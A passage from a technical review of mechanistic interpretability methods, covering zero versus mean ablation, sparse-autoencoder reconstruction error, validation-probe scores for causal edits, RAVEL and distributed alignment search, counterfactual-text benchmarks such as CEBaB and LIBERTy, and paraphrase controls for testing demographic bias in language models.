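Zeroing gives the most favorable result in the right-hand column, which Oskin attributes to most of what this model writes at a position lowering the predicted token's score. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes those contributions, so the token can end up with a higher score than in the intact model. This could also affect Oskin's separate finding that eight components are enough to produce a prediction, because that test also zeroes the rest of the position. Eight random components never reproduced the token in 115 attempts, so it clearly matters which components are chosen, but this doesn't show that the chosen eight would pass if the rest were replaced with means instead of zeros.

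*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies how models adapt to low-resource languages, also found that keep-only scores varied more under zero ablation. One set of heads scored well when all the other heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model were zeroed, yet removing that set did much less harm than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing the other heads may have removed interference.

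*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing values with zeros or with means gives similar results when the goal is to remove attention heads. Ablating the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for school mathematics problems lowered performance on those problems by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 points with means, and the uncertainties overlap.

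In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) identified the 1% of units in seven models that responded most to each of 67 grammatical patterns, including subject-verb agreement. Setting those units to zero lowered accuracy on the pattern by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. Ablating the selected units also lowered accuracy more than ablating random ones when the replacement value was a mean instead of zero.

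### Whether the question settles the method

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts defines a circuit only once someone also specifies the ablation and the score. In their view, the researcher has to decide what the task includes. They would replace values with zero to find what makes the model produce a name at all, and with the mean to find how it selects which name to produce. Some choices follow from the claim being tested (a circuit described by its connections calls for ablating connections), but for others they often see no clearly correct method.

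Li and Janson are stricter, at least for one question. They consider optimal ablation the right method for estimating the best performance the model could have reached without a component, and they consider the other methods' estimates poor. One can extend their reasoning to other questions. Someone who asks what the model would typically do without this input's information should average the results over many resampled values. Substituting the mean value takes less compute but only approximates that average, and it can fail because the output for an average value need not be the average of the outputs. For example, a later layer that responded only to plural values above 2 would respond to half of the resampled values but never to the mean of 1.6.

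The stricter view of the replacement value seems right, because the disagreements in the sports and compiled-program cases disappear once each question is written out in full. A full question also has to specify the prompts, since both the mean and the optimal constant change with them. Miller and colleagues are describing the questions that researchers have actually asked, such as "which components perform this task?", which specifies neither the prompts nor what counts as part of the task.

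### Real causes that look unimportant

Even with a well-chosen replacement, the measured effect of an ablation can understate a feature's role, because backup components may restore perhaps 70% of what the ablation removed. Researchers call this self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the remaining 30% of a large effect is usually still visible, but a small contributor could easily fall below the success threshold.

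Split features have a similar effect without any response from the model. A sparse autoencoder often divides one property among several features, so each accounts for part of the signal. If three features contributed equally to the full gap of 6 between our two sentences, ablating one would lower the logit difference from 3 to 1. The model would still write "are", so accuracy would not change. *Many Are My Names*, which studies how Gemma-3-4B represents the character it is speaking as, assumes two or three features per property, in line with published averages of about 1.5 to 3.

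The same paper reports a preliminary check in which ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour known to depend on it. It attributes this to feature splitting and to the model's use of several tokens, since a model that loses information at one position can derive it again from another. In our example, the model may have copied the plural from "keys" to the next word before the ablation.

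The paper gives no counts for this check, and the result has another possible explanation. The paper identifies what its features do by steering. If steering was also the evidence that the behaviours depended on these features, then perhaps the features can produce the behaviours when amplified but aren't normally needed for them. Ablating the whole group of related features, at every token where they are active, would help to decide between this explanation and splitting. If that removed the behaviour and ablating an equally large random group didn't, splitting would be the better explanation. If the behaviour survived both ablations, the features may not cause it in ordinary use.

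### Comparing with an unedited reconstruction

Ablating a feature with a sparse autoencoder can introduce a change that has nothing to do with the feature. The autoencoder rebuilds an activation only approximately, so that

h = ĥ + e

where ĥ is the reconstruction and e is the error. A common procedure encodes h, sets one feature to zero, decodes the result and passes it on to the later layers. With z for the feature's value and d for its direction, those layers receive ĥ − zd. Comparing this run with the unedited model mixes two changes, the removal of the feature and the loss of e.

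In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) separate a feature's effect from reconstruction error by also running the model on the autoencoder's reconstruction, ĥ, with no feature changed. They used film reviews, layer 7 of GPT-2 and an autoencoder with 32,768 features, and scored each ablation by the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". As an invented example, suppose this difference is 3.0 in the unedited model, 2.2 with the plain reconstruction and 2.0 with the feature ablated as well. The feature's effect is the drop from 2.2 to 2.0, which is 0.2. A comparison with the unedited model would give 1.0, five times as large, because it includes the 0.8 drop caused by reconstruction.

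The choice of control matters most for features that do nothing. Most features are already at zero on any one review, so ablating them leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Comparing the result with the plain reconstruction correctly gives an effect of zero, whereas comparing it with the unedited model would make every one of these features appear to shift the output by the same 0.8.

A researcher can avoid the problem by adding e back after the edit, which gives h − zd. This is the earlier ablation formula with c set to zero. The unedited model is then the right comparison, and the later layers receive nearly their normal activation. But e may contain some of the information the researcher meant to remove, such as a trace of the plural that the autoencoder failed to capture. If so, the model could still predict "are" even though the edit removed everything the feature contributed.

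## Checking that the edit changed the intended property and little else

If a model still writes "are" after an edit meant to make "keys" singular, either the edit failed to change the grammatical number stored in the edited activation, or the model doesn't use the number stored there. The output is the same in both cases, so the researcher has to check the edited activation before drawing a conclusion from the verb.

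Canby, Davies and colleagues check this with validation probes in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. A validation probe is a classifier that takes an activation and gives a probability for each value of a property, such as 0.9 for singular and 0.1 for plural. One probe covers the property the edit targets, here the subject's number, and others cover properties that should stay the same, such as the distractor's number. The researcher trains the probes on ordinary activations and applies them before and after the edit.

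Many editing methods also use a probe to choose the direction in which to push the activation. The validation probe must be a different one, trained on different sentences, because an edit designed to change one probe's output will do so whatever else it changes. If plural subjects mostly appeared with plural distractors in the training sentences, the probe for the subject's number could partly rely on the distractor's number. Canby and colleagues therefore discarded sentences until the two were independent.

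### Completeness and selectivity

The scores use the total variation distance between two probability distributions,

d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

where the sum runs over the property's possible values z. For a property with two values, this is just the difference in the probability of either value.

A counterfactual edit gives the property a new value, so after a perfect edit the probe would assign that value a probability of 1. Completeness measures how close the edit comes:

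completeness = 1 − d(P after, P target)

Selectivity measures how little the probe's answer for another property moved:

selectivity = 1 − d(P after, P before) / m

Here m is the largest shift possible from the starting point, which is the larger of max(P before) and 1 − min(P before). The combined score, which Canby and colleagues call reliability, is the harmonic mean:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

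Suppose an edit is meant to make the subject singular, and the probe then gives singular a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The edit also lowers the probability that the distractor is singular from 0.9 to 0.7. That is a shift of 0.2 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 0.78. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, about 0.83. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but almost no completeness, so its harmonic mean is close to 0, whereas its ordinary average would be about 0.5.

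A removal edit tries to delete the property without putting another value in its place. Canby and colleagues expect the probe to find all k values equally likely afterwards, and they rescale the distance so that the score still runs from 0 to 1:

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × d(P after, uniform)

If the probe still gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the distance from an even split is 0.3, so completeness is only 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. With the same probabilities, completeness would be 0.8 for a counterfactual edit meant to produce the more likely value.

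The researcher has to decide whether an ablation counts as removing the subject's number or changing it to singular. In a model that treats an unmarked noun as singular, as Pythia-70M seems to, zeroing the plural feature might make a probe assign probability 1 to a singular subject. The ablation would then score 0 if judged as a removal and 1 if judged as a change to singular.

### Scores on BERT and on larger models

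Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, an older language model that fills in a hidden word. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", it should prefer "locks" to "lock", despite the distractor "keys". They took sentences from Wikipedia, using 40% to train the validation probes, 40% to train the probes used to make the edits and 20% for testing. In the last layer, the validation probes identified whether the subject was singular or plural with 99.4% accuracy, and whether the distractor was with 88.4%.

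INLP and RLACE remove directions from which a linear classifier can predict the number. AlterRep uses the same directions as INLP but moves the activation along them to the opposite value. The other three methods search for a small change that flips a nonlinear probe's prediction. The table gives each method's last-layer scores at the intervention strength that gave its best combined score.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Combined |
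|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Counterfactual, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep reached a completeness of 1.00 with the same directions as INLP, so poor directions can't explain INLP's low completeness. Canby and colleagues suspect that removal itself causes the problem. Every English sentence of this kind has a singular or plural subject, so no natural activation represents a subject without number, and the probe was never trained on one. If so, the low scores may partly reflect how probes respond to unfamiliar activations.

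The ranking also depends on the layer. The nonlinear methods had the best combined scores in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep had the best in layers 10 to 12. The removal methods ranked last in almost every layer.

The scores generally tracked the edits' effect on BERT's choice of verb. Without edits, BERT preferred the correct verb 98.6% of the time. For most edit strengths, AlterRep made it almost always prefer the wrong one. The nonlinear methods had this effect only at strengths where their selectivity had fallen well below its value in the table. A researcher who tuned these edits only by their effect on the verb would have chosen settings that also disturbed the distractor's number.

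*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scores to Pythia-70M and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its own method calculates which change to the activation raises the logit difference fastest, then makes that change without using a probe. On the Wikipedia sentences, this method had a combined score of 0.87 in Llama and 0.89 in Pythia, compared with 0.77 and 0.49 for AlterRep. The paper tested no removal methods, so its results don't show whether the gap found in BERT persists in larger models.

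By default, Khorasani and colleagues edit the last layer, where the logit difference is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Their edit is certain to raise that difference, so a flipped verb would prove little, and they judge the edit only by validation probes. But the last layer's activation also selects the next word, so a probe for the subject's number may largely be detecting which verb the model is about to produce. If so, high completeness at that layer would add little evidence beyond the flipped verb.

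Some of their selectivity scores are also less impressive than they look. On four sets of template sentences, all four methods scored a perfect 1.00 in both models. The edits were supposed to leave the type of the most recent preposition unchanged, but these sets probably contain too little variation in prepositions for an edit to disturb the probe's predictions. Selectivity was usually lower on the sets built around prepositional phrases.

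### RAVEL's test for patched attributes

A researcher can also check an edit by asking the model about the property. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a patching benchmark built on this idea. To test a proposed "continent" feature, it runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the feature's value with its value from "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The same patch in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

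The Cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute where the edit changes the answer to the other city's value. The Iso score is the share of prompts about other attributes where the answer stays correct, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is the average of the two. Besides cities, the benchmark covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and it uses only prompts that the unedited model mostly answers correctly.

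Huang and colleagues tested several ways of finding features in Llama2-7B. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a set of directions by training on patches that should change the target attribute. Its multi-task version (MDAS) also trains on patches that should leave the other attributes unchanged. The table shows percentages on entities held out of training, with a harmonic mean added for comparison.

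| Method and entities | Cause | Iso | RAVEL score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, cities | 24 | 82 | 53 | 37 |
| DAS, cities | 73 | 51 | 62 | 60 |
| MDAS, cities | 57 | 90 | 73 | 70 |
| MDAS, verbs | 9 | 90 | 50 | 16 |

The plain average of the Cause and Iso scores overstates how well weak edits work. Llama2-7B answers about 95% of the verb prompts correctly, so an edit that did nothing would have an Iso score near 95%, a Cause score near 0 and an overall score of about 48%. MDAS scores only slightly higher than that on verbs.

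In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) measured this effect in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They followed *MIB*'s version of the test, in which half of the prompts ask about the edited attribute. Averaged over layers, patching a random set of directions scored 50% to 62%, and DAS scored 57% to 75%. Copying the whole activation did worse than the random patch in every comparison, because it also changes the attributes that should stay the same. A RAVEL score is therefore hard to interpret without a random patch's score for comparison.

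Some failures on Iso may come from the model rather than the edit. Huang and colleagues found country and language hard to separate with all five supervised methods they tried, and latitude and longitude too. If the model infers a city's language from its country, a perfect edit that moved Paris to Japan would also make the model answer "Japanese" for the language, which would count as an error on Iso. The test also requires Paris to stay in Europe after the move. Iso is a fair standard for a claim that the model stores two attributes separately, but it can reject a successful edit when the claim is only that the edit changed the country.

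### When a probe misreads the edit

RAVEL measures what the model does with the edited activation, while a validation probe measures only what a classifier can extract from it. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer of one part of BAGEL, a model for text and images, yet edits at the layers that looked most promising had no selective effect. An edit can therefore have a completeness of 1 even if it changed only a copy of the information that later layers don't use. If the verb then stays "are", this suggests that the model doesn't use that copy, but it may still get the subject's number from somewhere else.

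A probe can also miss the same information that the edit misses. A linear edit may remove everything a linear probe can detect but leave information that a nonlinear classifier or the model's later layers could still use. When Canby and colleagues switched from nonlinear to linear validation probes, both removal methods scored higher on completeness, although their order stayed the same.

Using different kinds of probes helps expose such cases. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) describes edits to attention heads that were meant to make a hard problem register as easy. In a Qwen model, the edits lowered one validation probe's difficulty reading by 0.135 but raised the reading of a probe from another family by 0.023. A random edit lowered the first probe's reading by 0.370, more than the targeted edits did.

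Correlated properties can also make a probe misleading. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports tests on classifiers that did not use a certain concept. A probe for the concept was about 50% accurate, as it should be, when the concept was unrelated to the classifier's task. The probe's accuracy rose as the concept became more correlated with the task, even though the concept was still absent.

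*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which probing makes a correct removal edit look like a failure. In an imaginary language with two verbs, "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The model stores the choice of verb along one axis and its number along another. Erasing the number axis is the right edit, but a probe could still infer the number from the verb, so the edit would appear to have removed nothing. To make the probe fail, the edit would have to erase the choice of verb as well, and it would then no longer be selective.

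One solution is to combine the part of an activation that encodes the concept with the remaining part of a randomly chosen activation, which breaks the correlation between the two parts, and then measure the remaining information from the model's own next-word probabilities, without a probe. By this measure, a linear removal method called LEACE erased 78% of the information about verb number in GPT-2 Large, compared with 69% when the correlation was left in place. The gap was usually much wider for opinions about a restaurant's food, noise or service, which tend to go together in a review. The drawback is that many of the recombined activations would never occur on natural text.

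Balanced training data, as in the BERT experiment, also reduces the problem, but only for properties the researcher thought to balance. Selectivity is similarly limited to the properties the researcher thought to measure. In that experiment it measured only changes to the distractor's number, so an edit could have disrupted the verb's tense and still scored perfectly. Checking the model's general behaviour for side effects can catch some of this damage.

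### What a removed property should look like

Researchers disagree about what a probe should output once a property has been removed. About 70% of the subjects in the BERT test data are singular. Canby and colleagues argue that the probe should still give 50% to each value, because its output should reflect what the activation encodes, and an activation without number favours neither. The information measure of Guerner and colleagues instead implies about 70% singular, because it counts number as removed when the rest of the activation leaves the probabilities at their overall frequencies.

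Canby and colleagues accept the base rate for another purpose, hiding a protected attribute such as gender from anyone who might try to recover it. In that case, the tester trains a new probe on the edited activations, and if no information about the attribute is left, the probe can at best learn the overall frequencies. A model under study is not retrained this way, so Canby and colleagues see no reason for its reading to settle at the base rate.

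The choice affects the score considerably. If a probe assigned 70% probability to singular for every edited activation, it could not tell sentences apart, but completeness would be only 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The removal methods scored about 0.3 on BERT, so a probe that fell back on the base rate could explain only part of their shortfall.

The argument for an even split seems weak in practice. A validation probe is trained on data in which singular subjects are more common, and it isn't trained to output 50% when the evidence is missing. Training it on equal numbers of singular and plural subjects would make the two standards agree. It also helps to check whether the probe's output still differs between sentences that originally had singular subjects and those that had plural ones. If it doesn't, this probe can no longer recover grammatical number, whatever constant it outputs.

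Probe accuracy gives a rough version of this check. *AbsTopK* (2025) ablates the sparse-autoencoder features most relevant to one class and measures the change in probe accuracy for that class and for the others. With two balanced classes, removing the property should lower the target probe's accuracy to 50%. A larger fall is a warning sign, because an edit that swapped singular and plural would bring accuracy close to 0 even though the activation still encoded grammatical number as clearly as before.

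## Counterfactual prompts as the reference

A validation probe can show that an edit made "keys" singular inside the model, but not how strongly the model should then prefer "is". The model's output on a counterfactual prompt, which makes the same change in the text, can serve as the reference for that. If the edit changed only the subject's number, the edited run on "The keys near the cabinet" should give the same output as an unedited run on the counterfactual prompt "The key near the cabinet". In the running example, the logit difference between "are" and "is" is −3 after the counterfactual prompt, so a perfect edit on "keys" would lower it from 3 to −3.

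### Two ways to score the match

Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, measure the individual causal concept effect, which is the change in a model's output when one concept in a text changes and the rest of the situation stays the same. With x for the original text, x′ for the counterfactual text and N for the model's output probabilities,

effect = N(x′) − N(x)

We can use an edit to the model's activations to estimate this effect by subtracting N(x) from the edited output for x. The error is the distance between the estimate and the real effect, averaged over many pairs of texts. With Euclidean distance, N(x) cancels, so the error for one pair is the distance between the edited output and the output for the counterfactual text.

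Suppose that "are" and "is" are the only candidates and that an edit lowers the logit difference from 3 to −1.

| Run | P("are") | P("is") | Change in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, "keys" | 0.95 | 0.05 | |
| Unedited, "key" | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.90, +0.90 |
| Edited, "keys" | 0.27 | 0.73 | −0.68, +0.68 |

The edit falls short by 0.22 on each verb, so its error is √(0.22² + 0.22²), or about 0.31. An edit that did nothing would have an error of about 1.3. Abraham and colleagues also report two distances that can be zero, a perfect score, for an imperfect edit. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two changes, so it is zero for this edit. The norm difference compares only their sizes, so it is zero for any change of the right size, even one in the wrong direction.

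Interchange intervention accuracy uses a different reference, an algorithm that the researcher writes. For subject-verb agreement, the algorithm could store the subject's number and choose the verb that matches it. The researcher takes a base sentence and a source sentence, replaces the number the algorithm stored for the base with the one from the source, and makes the corresponding patch in the model. The accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the model and the algorithm choose the same verb.

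Combining "key" or "keys" with "cabinet" or "cabinets" gives four sentences and 16 ordered pairs of base and source. In eight of these pairs, the two subjects have the same number, so the verb should not change. If a patch leaves the verb unchanged in those eight and flips it in six of the other eight, its accuracy is 14/16, or 88%. But a patch that did nothing would score 50%, provided the model gets all four sentences right. Reporting accuracy separately for the pairs whose subjects differ in number is more informative, because it gives 75% for the first patch and 0% for the one that does nothing.

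According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score on every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the model and the algorithm. Researchers can rarely test them all. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues analyse a puzzle with only four shapes, each of three kinds, and changing two stored values at once already allows 531,441 combinations of inputs. A language model's accuracy is therefore an estimate from a sample of interventions.

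The two measures can disagree about the same edit. Suppose the nearby plural noun causes the model to write "are" after "The key near the cabinets". If an edit makes the subject of "The keys near the cabinets" singular, the expected output is "are" when the reference is the counterfactual prompt, but "is" when the reference is the algorithm. An edit that reproduces the model's mistake therefore succeeds by the first measure but counts as evidence against the algorithm by the second. The second result is reasonable, since the algorithm doesn't describe what this model does. Delisle and Tan avoided the conflict by keeping only sentence pairs that the unedited model got right.

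### Learning which part of an activation to swap

A low interchange accuracy can also mean that the researcher swapped the wrong part of the activation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂" from two inputs, each 0 or 1. It has two hidden units,

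h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If h₁ stored the first input, copying it from the source should change the answer to "true". The copied value is 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the total is only 1.54 and the network still answers "false".

The network does store its inputs separately, but its two hidden units are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the activation back, swaps the first coordinate and then restores the rotation, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28. Their total is 1.88, and the answer is "true". The first test led to the rejection of a correct claim because it relied on the assumption that the network stores each input in an individual unit.

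Distributed alignment search, the method mentioned earlier in connection with RAVEL, learns the rotation instead of guessing it. If R is a rotation matrix, h the base activation and h\* the source activation, the edited activation is

h′ = Rᵀ [ first k coordinates of Rh\*, remaining coordinates of Rh ]

The search adjusts R by gradient descent until the edited model gives the answers the algorithm predicts, while the model's weights stay fixed. When k is 1, this is the patch along a single direction d from the first section, with d as the first row of R. The researcher still has to choose k. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains a separate rotation for each candidate k and keeps the best, then scores it on swaps held out of training. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns k together with the rotation.

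Geiger and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on two tasks. In one, a small network classified whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, equal or unequal. In the other, a language model determined whether one sentence implied another when the two differed in a single word, as with "dog" and "mammal". When they examined the swapped parts, they found that the small network stored whether each pair was equal, separately from the objects themselves. The language model's swapped part was supposed to hold the relation between the two words, but it could be split into separate representations of each word.

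So an intervention can score perfectly even when the claim about it is too strong. A swap that carried the whole noun "key" would flip the verb just as reliably as one that carried only its grammatical number. The researcher has to distinguish the two by asking the model about something else the noun determines, as RAVEL does for cities. A learned subspace can also succeed by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and checking for this requires a separate test.

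### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

Agreement pairs are easy to write because changing the subject's number takes one letter. Abraham and colleagues built a benchmark for concepts that spread over a whole text. They took 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews and had people rewrite them so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or absent, with everything else unchanged. For example, a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter might be rewritten to praise the waiter too. The originals and rewrites total 15,089 texts. Five people checked each text, and a majority agreed that the rewrite had achieved its goal for 99% of the rewritten aspects.

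Abraham and colleagues then trained language models to predict a review's star rating. For each pair of texts, they compared the measured change in the model's output with the change that various explanation methods predicted. Two of these methods, INLP and CausaLM, work on the model's representation of the review. INLP is one of the linear removal methods tested on BERT in the previous section. CausaLM trains a new version of the model whose representation no longer contains the aspect, so it isn't an edit in the sense used here.

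A simple baseline predicted the model's output for the rewritten text by using its output for an unrelated review that a classifier had given the same four aspect labels. This baseline did best overall. INLP matched it on cosine distance but not on the other two measures, so INLP's edits moved the rating in roughly the right direction but by the wrong amount.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the removal methods. INLP and CausaLM can only estimate what happens when an aspect disappears from the review, and neither uses the new value the rewriter was asked for. They therefore predict the same change whether the rewriter leaves out the service or calls it terrible. The result is stronger evidence against using them as general predictors of a model's behaviour than it is that they fail to remove the aspect.

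### Training a model so that the edit matches

The same pairs of texts can serve as training data. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) train a copy of the model they want to explain on two objectives. First, the copy must give the same output as the original model on an ordinary review. For the second, they patch a fixed slice of the copy's activations with values from any other review that has, for example, the desired service quality. The copy's output must then match the original model's output on the rewritten review. Since the patch is the only source of information about the new service quality, training forces the copy to keep that information in the slice.

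For BERT, the best earlier methods had a Euclidean error of 0.74, compared with 0.45 for the patched copy. The error depended heavily on the quality of the counterfactual texts. A variant that receives the requested change as an extra input token also had an error of 0.45 when trained on human-written rewrites, but 0.63 when trained on existing reviews with matching labels.

Wu and colleagues created the slice for service quality by training the copy, so this success doesn't show that the original BERT has one. The copy could match the original's outputs while computing them differently. The researchers argue more modestly that the copy predicts ratings about as well as the original and could replace it. For someone studying how an existing model works, the copy is more useful as a demonstration that an internal edit can closely match the effect of a counterfactual text when the model has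 a suitable place for the edit.

Even so, a written counterfactual can be just as good as the patched copy. Wu and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite each review and ran the original model on the result. The error was 0.43 when explaining GPT-2, against 0.41 for the patched copy. For an older type of network, the rewrites had the lower error, 0.49 against 0.54.

### Counterfactuals from a known process

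People who rewrite a restaurant review can only guess how its author would have described a better waiter. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) point out that producing the true counterfactual requires knowing the whole process that generated the text, which is impossible for real reviews. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by defining the process that generates the text themselves.

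Toker and colleagues wrote causal models for nurse interviews about workplace violence, symptom descriptions on a medical forum, and job applicants' personal statements. Each model specifies which concepts influence which others and by how much, with some random noise. To produce a text, they draw the noise, calculate the concepts' values, and choose a persona for the author and a template for the text. GPT-4o then writes the text with random sampling switched off. For the counterfactual, they keep the noise, persona and template, change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

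The new benchmark reversed an earlier ranking. Gat and colleagues had found that asking a language model to rewrite the review gave the most accurate estimates on the restaurant data. The table compares the errors from their study with those from *LIBERTy*. Each error is the average of the three distances across five explained models. The exception is LEACE, the linear removal method from the previous section, which was tested only on the symptom texts and only on models with public weights.

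| How the effect was estimated | Error, restaurant reviews | Error, *LIBERTy* |
|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites the text | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Another text with the same predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| The nearest text, judged by a model trained on the task | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| LEACE removes the concept from the activations | | 0.65 |

Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how a person edits a short review, and the restaurant benchmark uses such human edits as its reference. In *LIBERTy*, the reference follows an invented causal model, and a text drawn from the same process approximates it better than a language model's edit does. If this is right, part of the language models' earlier success came from the similarity between their edits and people's.

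On the symptom texts, LEACE had an error of 0.65, slightly better than the language model's rewrites at 0.67 but worse than matching at 0.36. Toker and colleagues also checked whether each method ranks the effects of different changes in the right order, a requirement that Gat and colleagues call order-faithfulness. LEACE agreed with the real order 46% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

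These counterfactuals can be a poor reference for judging an internal edit. In the job-application data, gender affects an applicant's quality only through other concepts, such as education and work experience, so changing the gender also changes the education and experience described in the new text. An edit that changed only the encoded gender would not, and should not, reproduce the model's response to that text. The restaurant pairs are a better reference for such an edit because the rewriters tried to hold the other aspects fixed. *LIBERTy*'s pairs suit claims about the total effect of changing an applicant's circumstances.

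### When a paraphrase changes as many answers

All these comparisons assume that the model responds to the property the writer meant to change. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this assumption on 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender did not affect the diagnosis. When they replaced every gendered word with its opposite, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference is well within chance, so the 14.9% does not by itself show gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small gap that chance is less likely to explain (p = 0.04).

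Yang and colleagues explain the problem using the idea of a compound treatment, from medical statistics. A compound treatment bundles the factor of interest with other things, as when a pill contains both a drug and a filler that may have its own effects. Every change to a prompt is a compound treatment because a property can only reach the model through particular words. Replacing "he" with "she" changes the gender, but it also changes the tokens, how common they are and what usually follows them. Adding "female patient" at the start would also change the gender, but the model might respond differently.

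To correct for this, they compare the targeted change with a paraphrase of the same size. They calculate the share of tokens that the targeted change replaces and ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that replaces a similar share, allowing up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point. In one case, the gender swap altered one token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly". The size has to match because paraphrases that replace more tokens have larger effects. On one question about whether a patient could manage at home, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase replaced 5% of the tokens and 14% when it replaced 60%.

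The test then works on each prompt separately. If D measures how far the model's answer probabilities move, the excess for prompt i is

Δᵢ = D(original, targeted change) − D(original, paraphrase)

and the paired test asks whether the average excess is above zero:

t = mean(Δ) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the excesses and n the number of prompts. With an average excess of 0.010, a standard deviation of 0.05 and 100 prompts (invented numbers), t is 2 and p is about 0.02. That would be significant in a single test. If it were one of 12 tests, the Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.004, and it would not.

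For D, Yang and colleagues recommend measures that use the whole probability distribution rather than counts of changed answers. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer stays the same, so a count would miss the change. In their simulations, the distribution measures detected moderate effects that the counts mostly missed.

### What survived the comparison

Yang and colleagues used this method to re-examine MedPerturb, a 2025 dataset whose makers had concluded that changes of gender and style affect models more than they affect human experts. They made four kinds of change to 100 patient descriptions: swapping the gender, removing it, adding expressions of uncertainty and adding colourful language. With three questions per patient, two Llama models and five measures, this made 120 tests. Only five remained significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model.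 Swapping or removing the gender had no significant effect beyond that of a paraphrase in any test.

The five positive results are less secure than they look. Adding colourful language often changes more than half of a description, and GPT-5.2 frequently couldn't paraphrase the text that heavily while keeping its meaning. Most of these paraphrases came close to the same amount of change, but some fell far short, which biases the comparison towards finding an effect. For the gender changes, 98% of the paraphrases were within the permitted margin.

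The negative results also have limits, since a hundred patients is a small sample. Even a slight rewording can shift the emphasis of a medical text, so some paraphrases may have changed the meaning and made an effect of gender harder to detect. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the effects of gender as indistinguishable from those of paraphrasing, which is a weaker claim than saying gender has no effect. They also checked that the method can detect an obvious effect. When they swapped the gender and asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, far more than after a paraphrase.

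The method also detected a real bias. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gendered words changed less than one percentage point more answers than paraphrasing did, so a count of changed answers would suggest almost no bias. But the change had a consistent direction. They fitted

change in log-odds of "professor" = β × direction + noise

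with direction set to +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. The estimate of β was about −0.5 in both models. The models' preferences were usually so strong that a shift of this size rarely changed the answer, but it was far too consistent to be chance.

This result casts some doubt on another of their re-analyses. In a benchmark of decisions about people, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by 1.00 on average in the larger Llama model, yet none of the 14 demographic comparisons passed the paraphrase control. All of these tests measured the size of the change and not its direction. Paraphrases that raise the log-odds in some cases and lower them in others could produce changes just as large without any consistent shift. The analysis therefore doesn't rule out a consistent demographic effect like the one they found in the biographies.

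### A paraphrase control for patching

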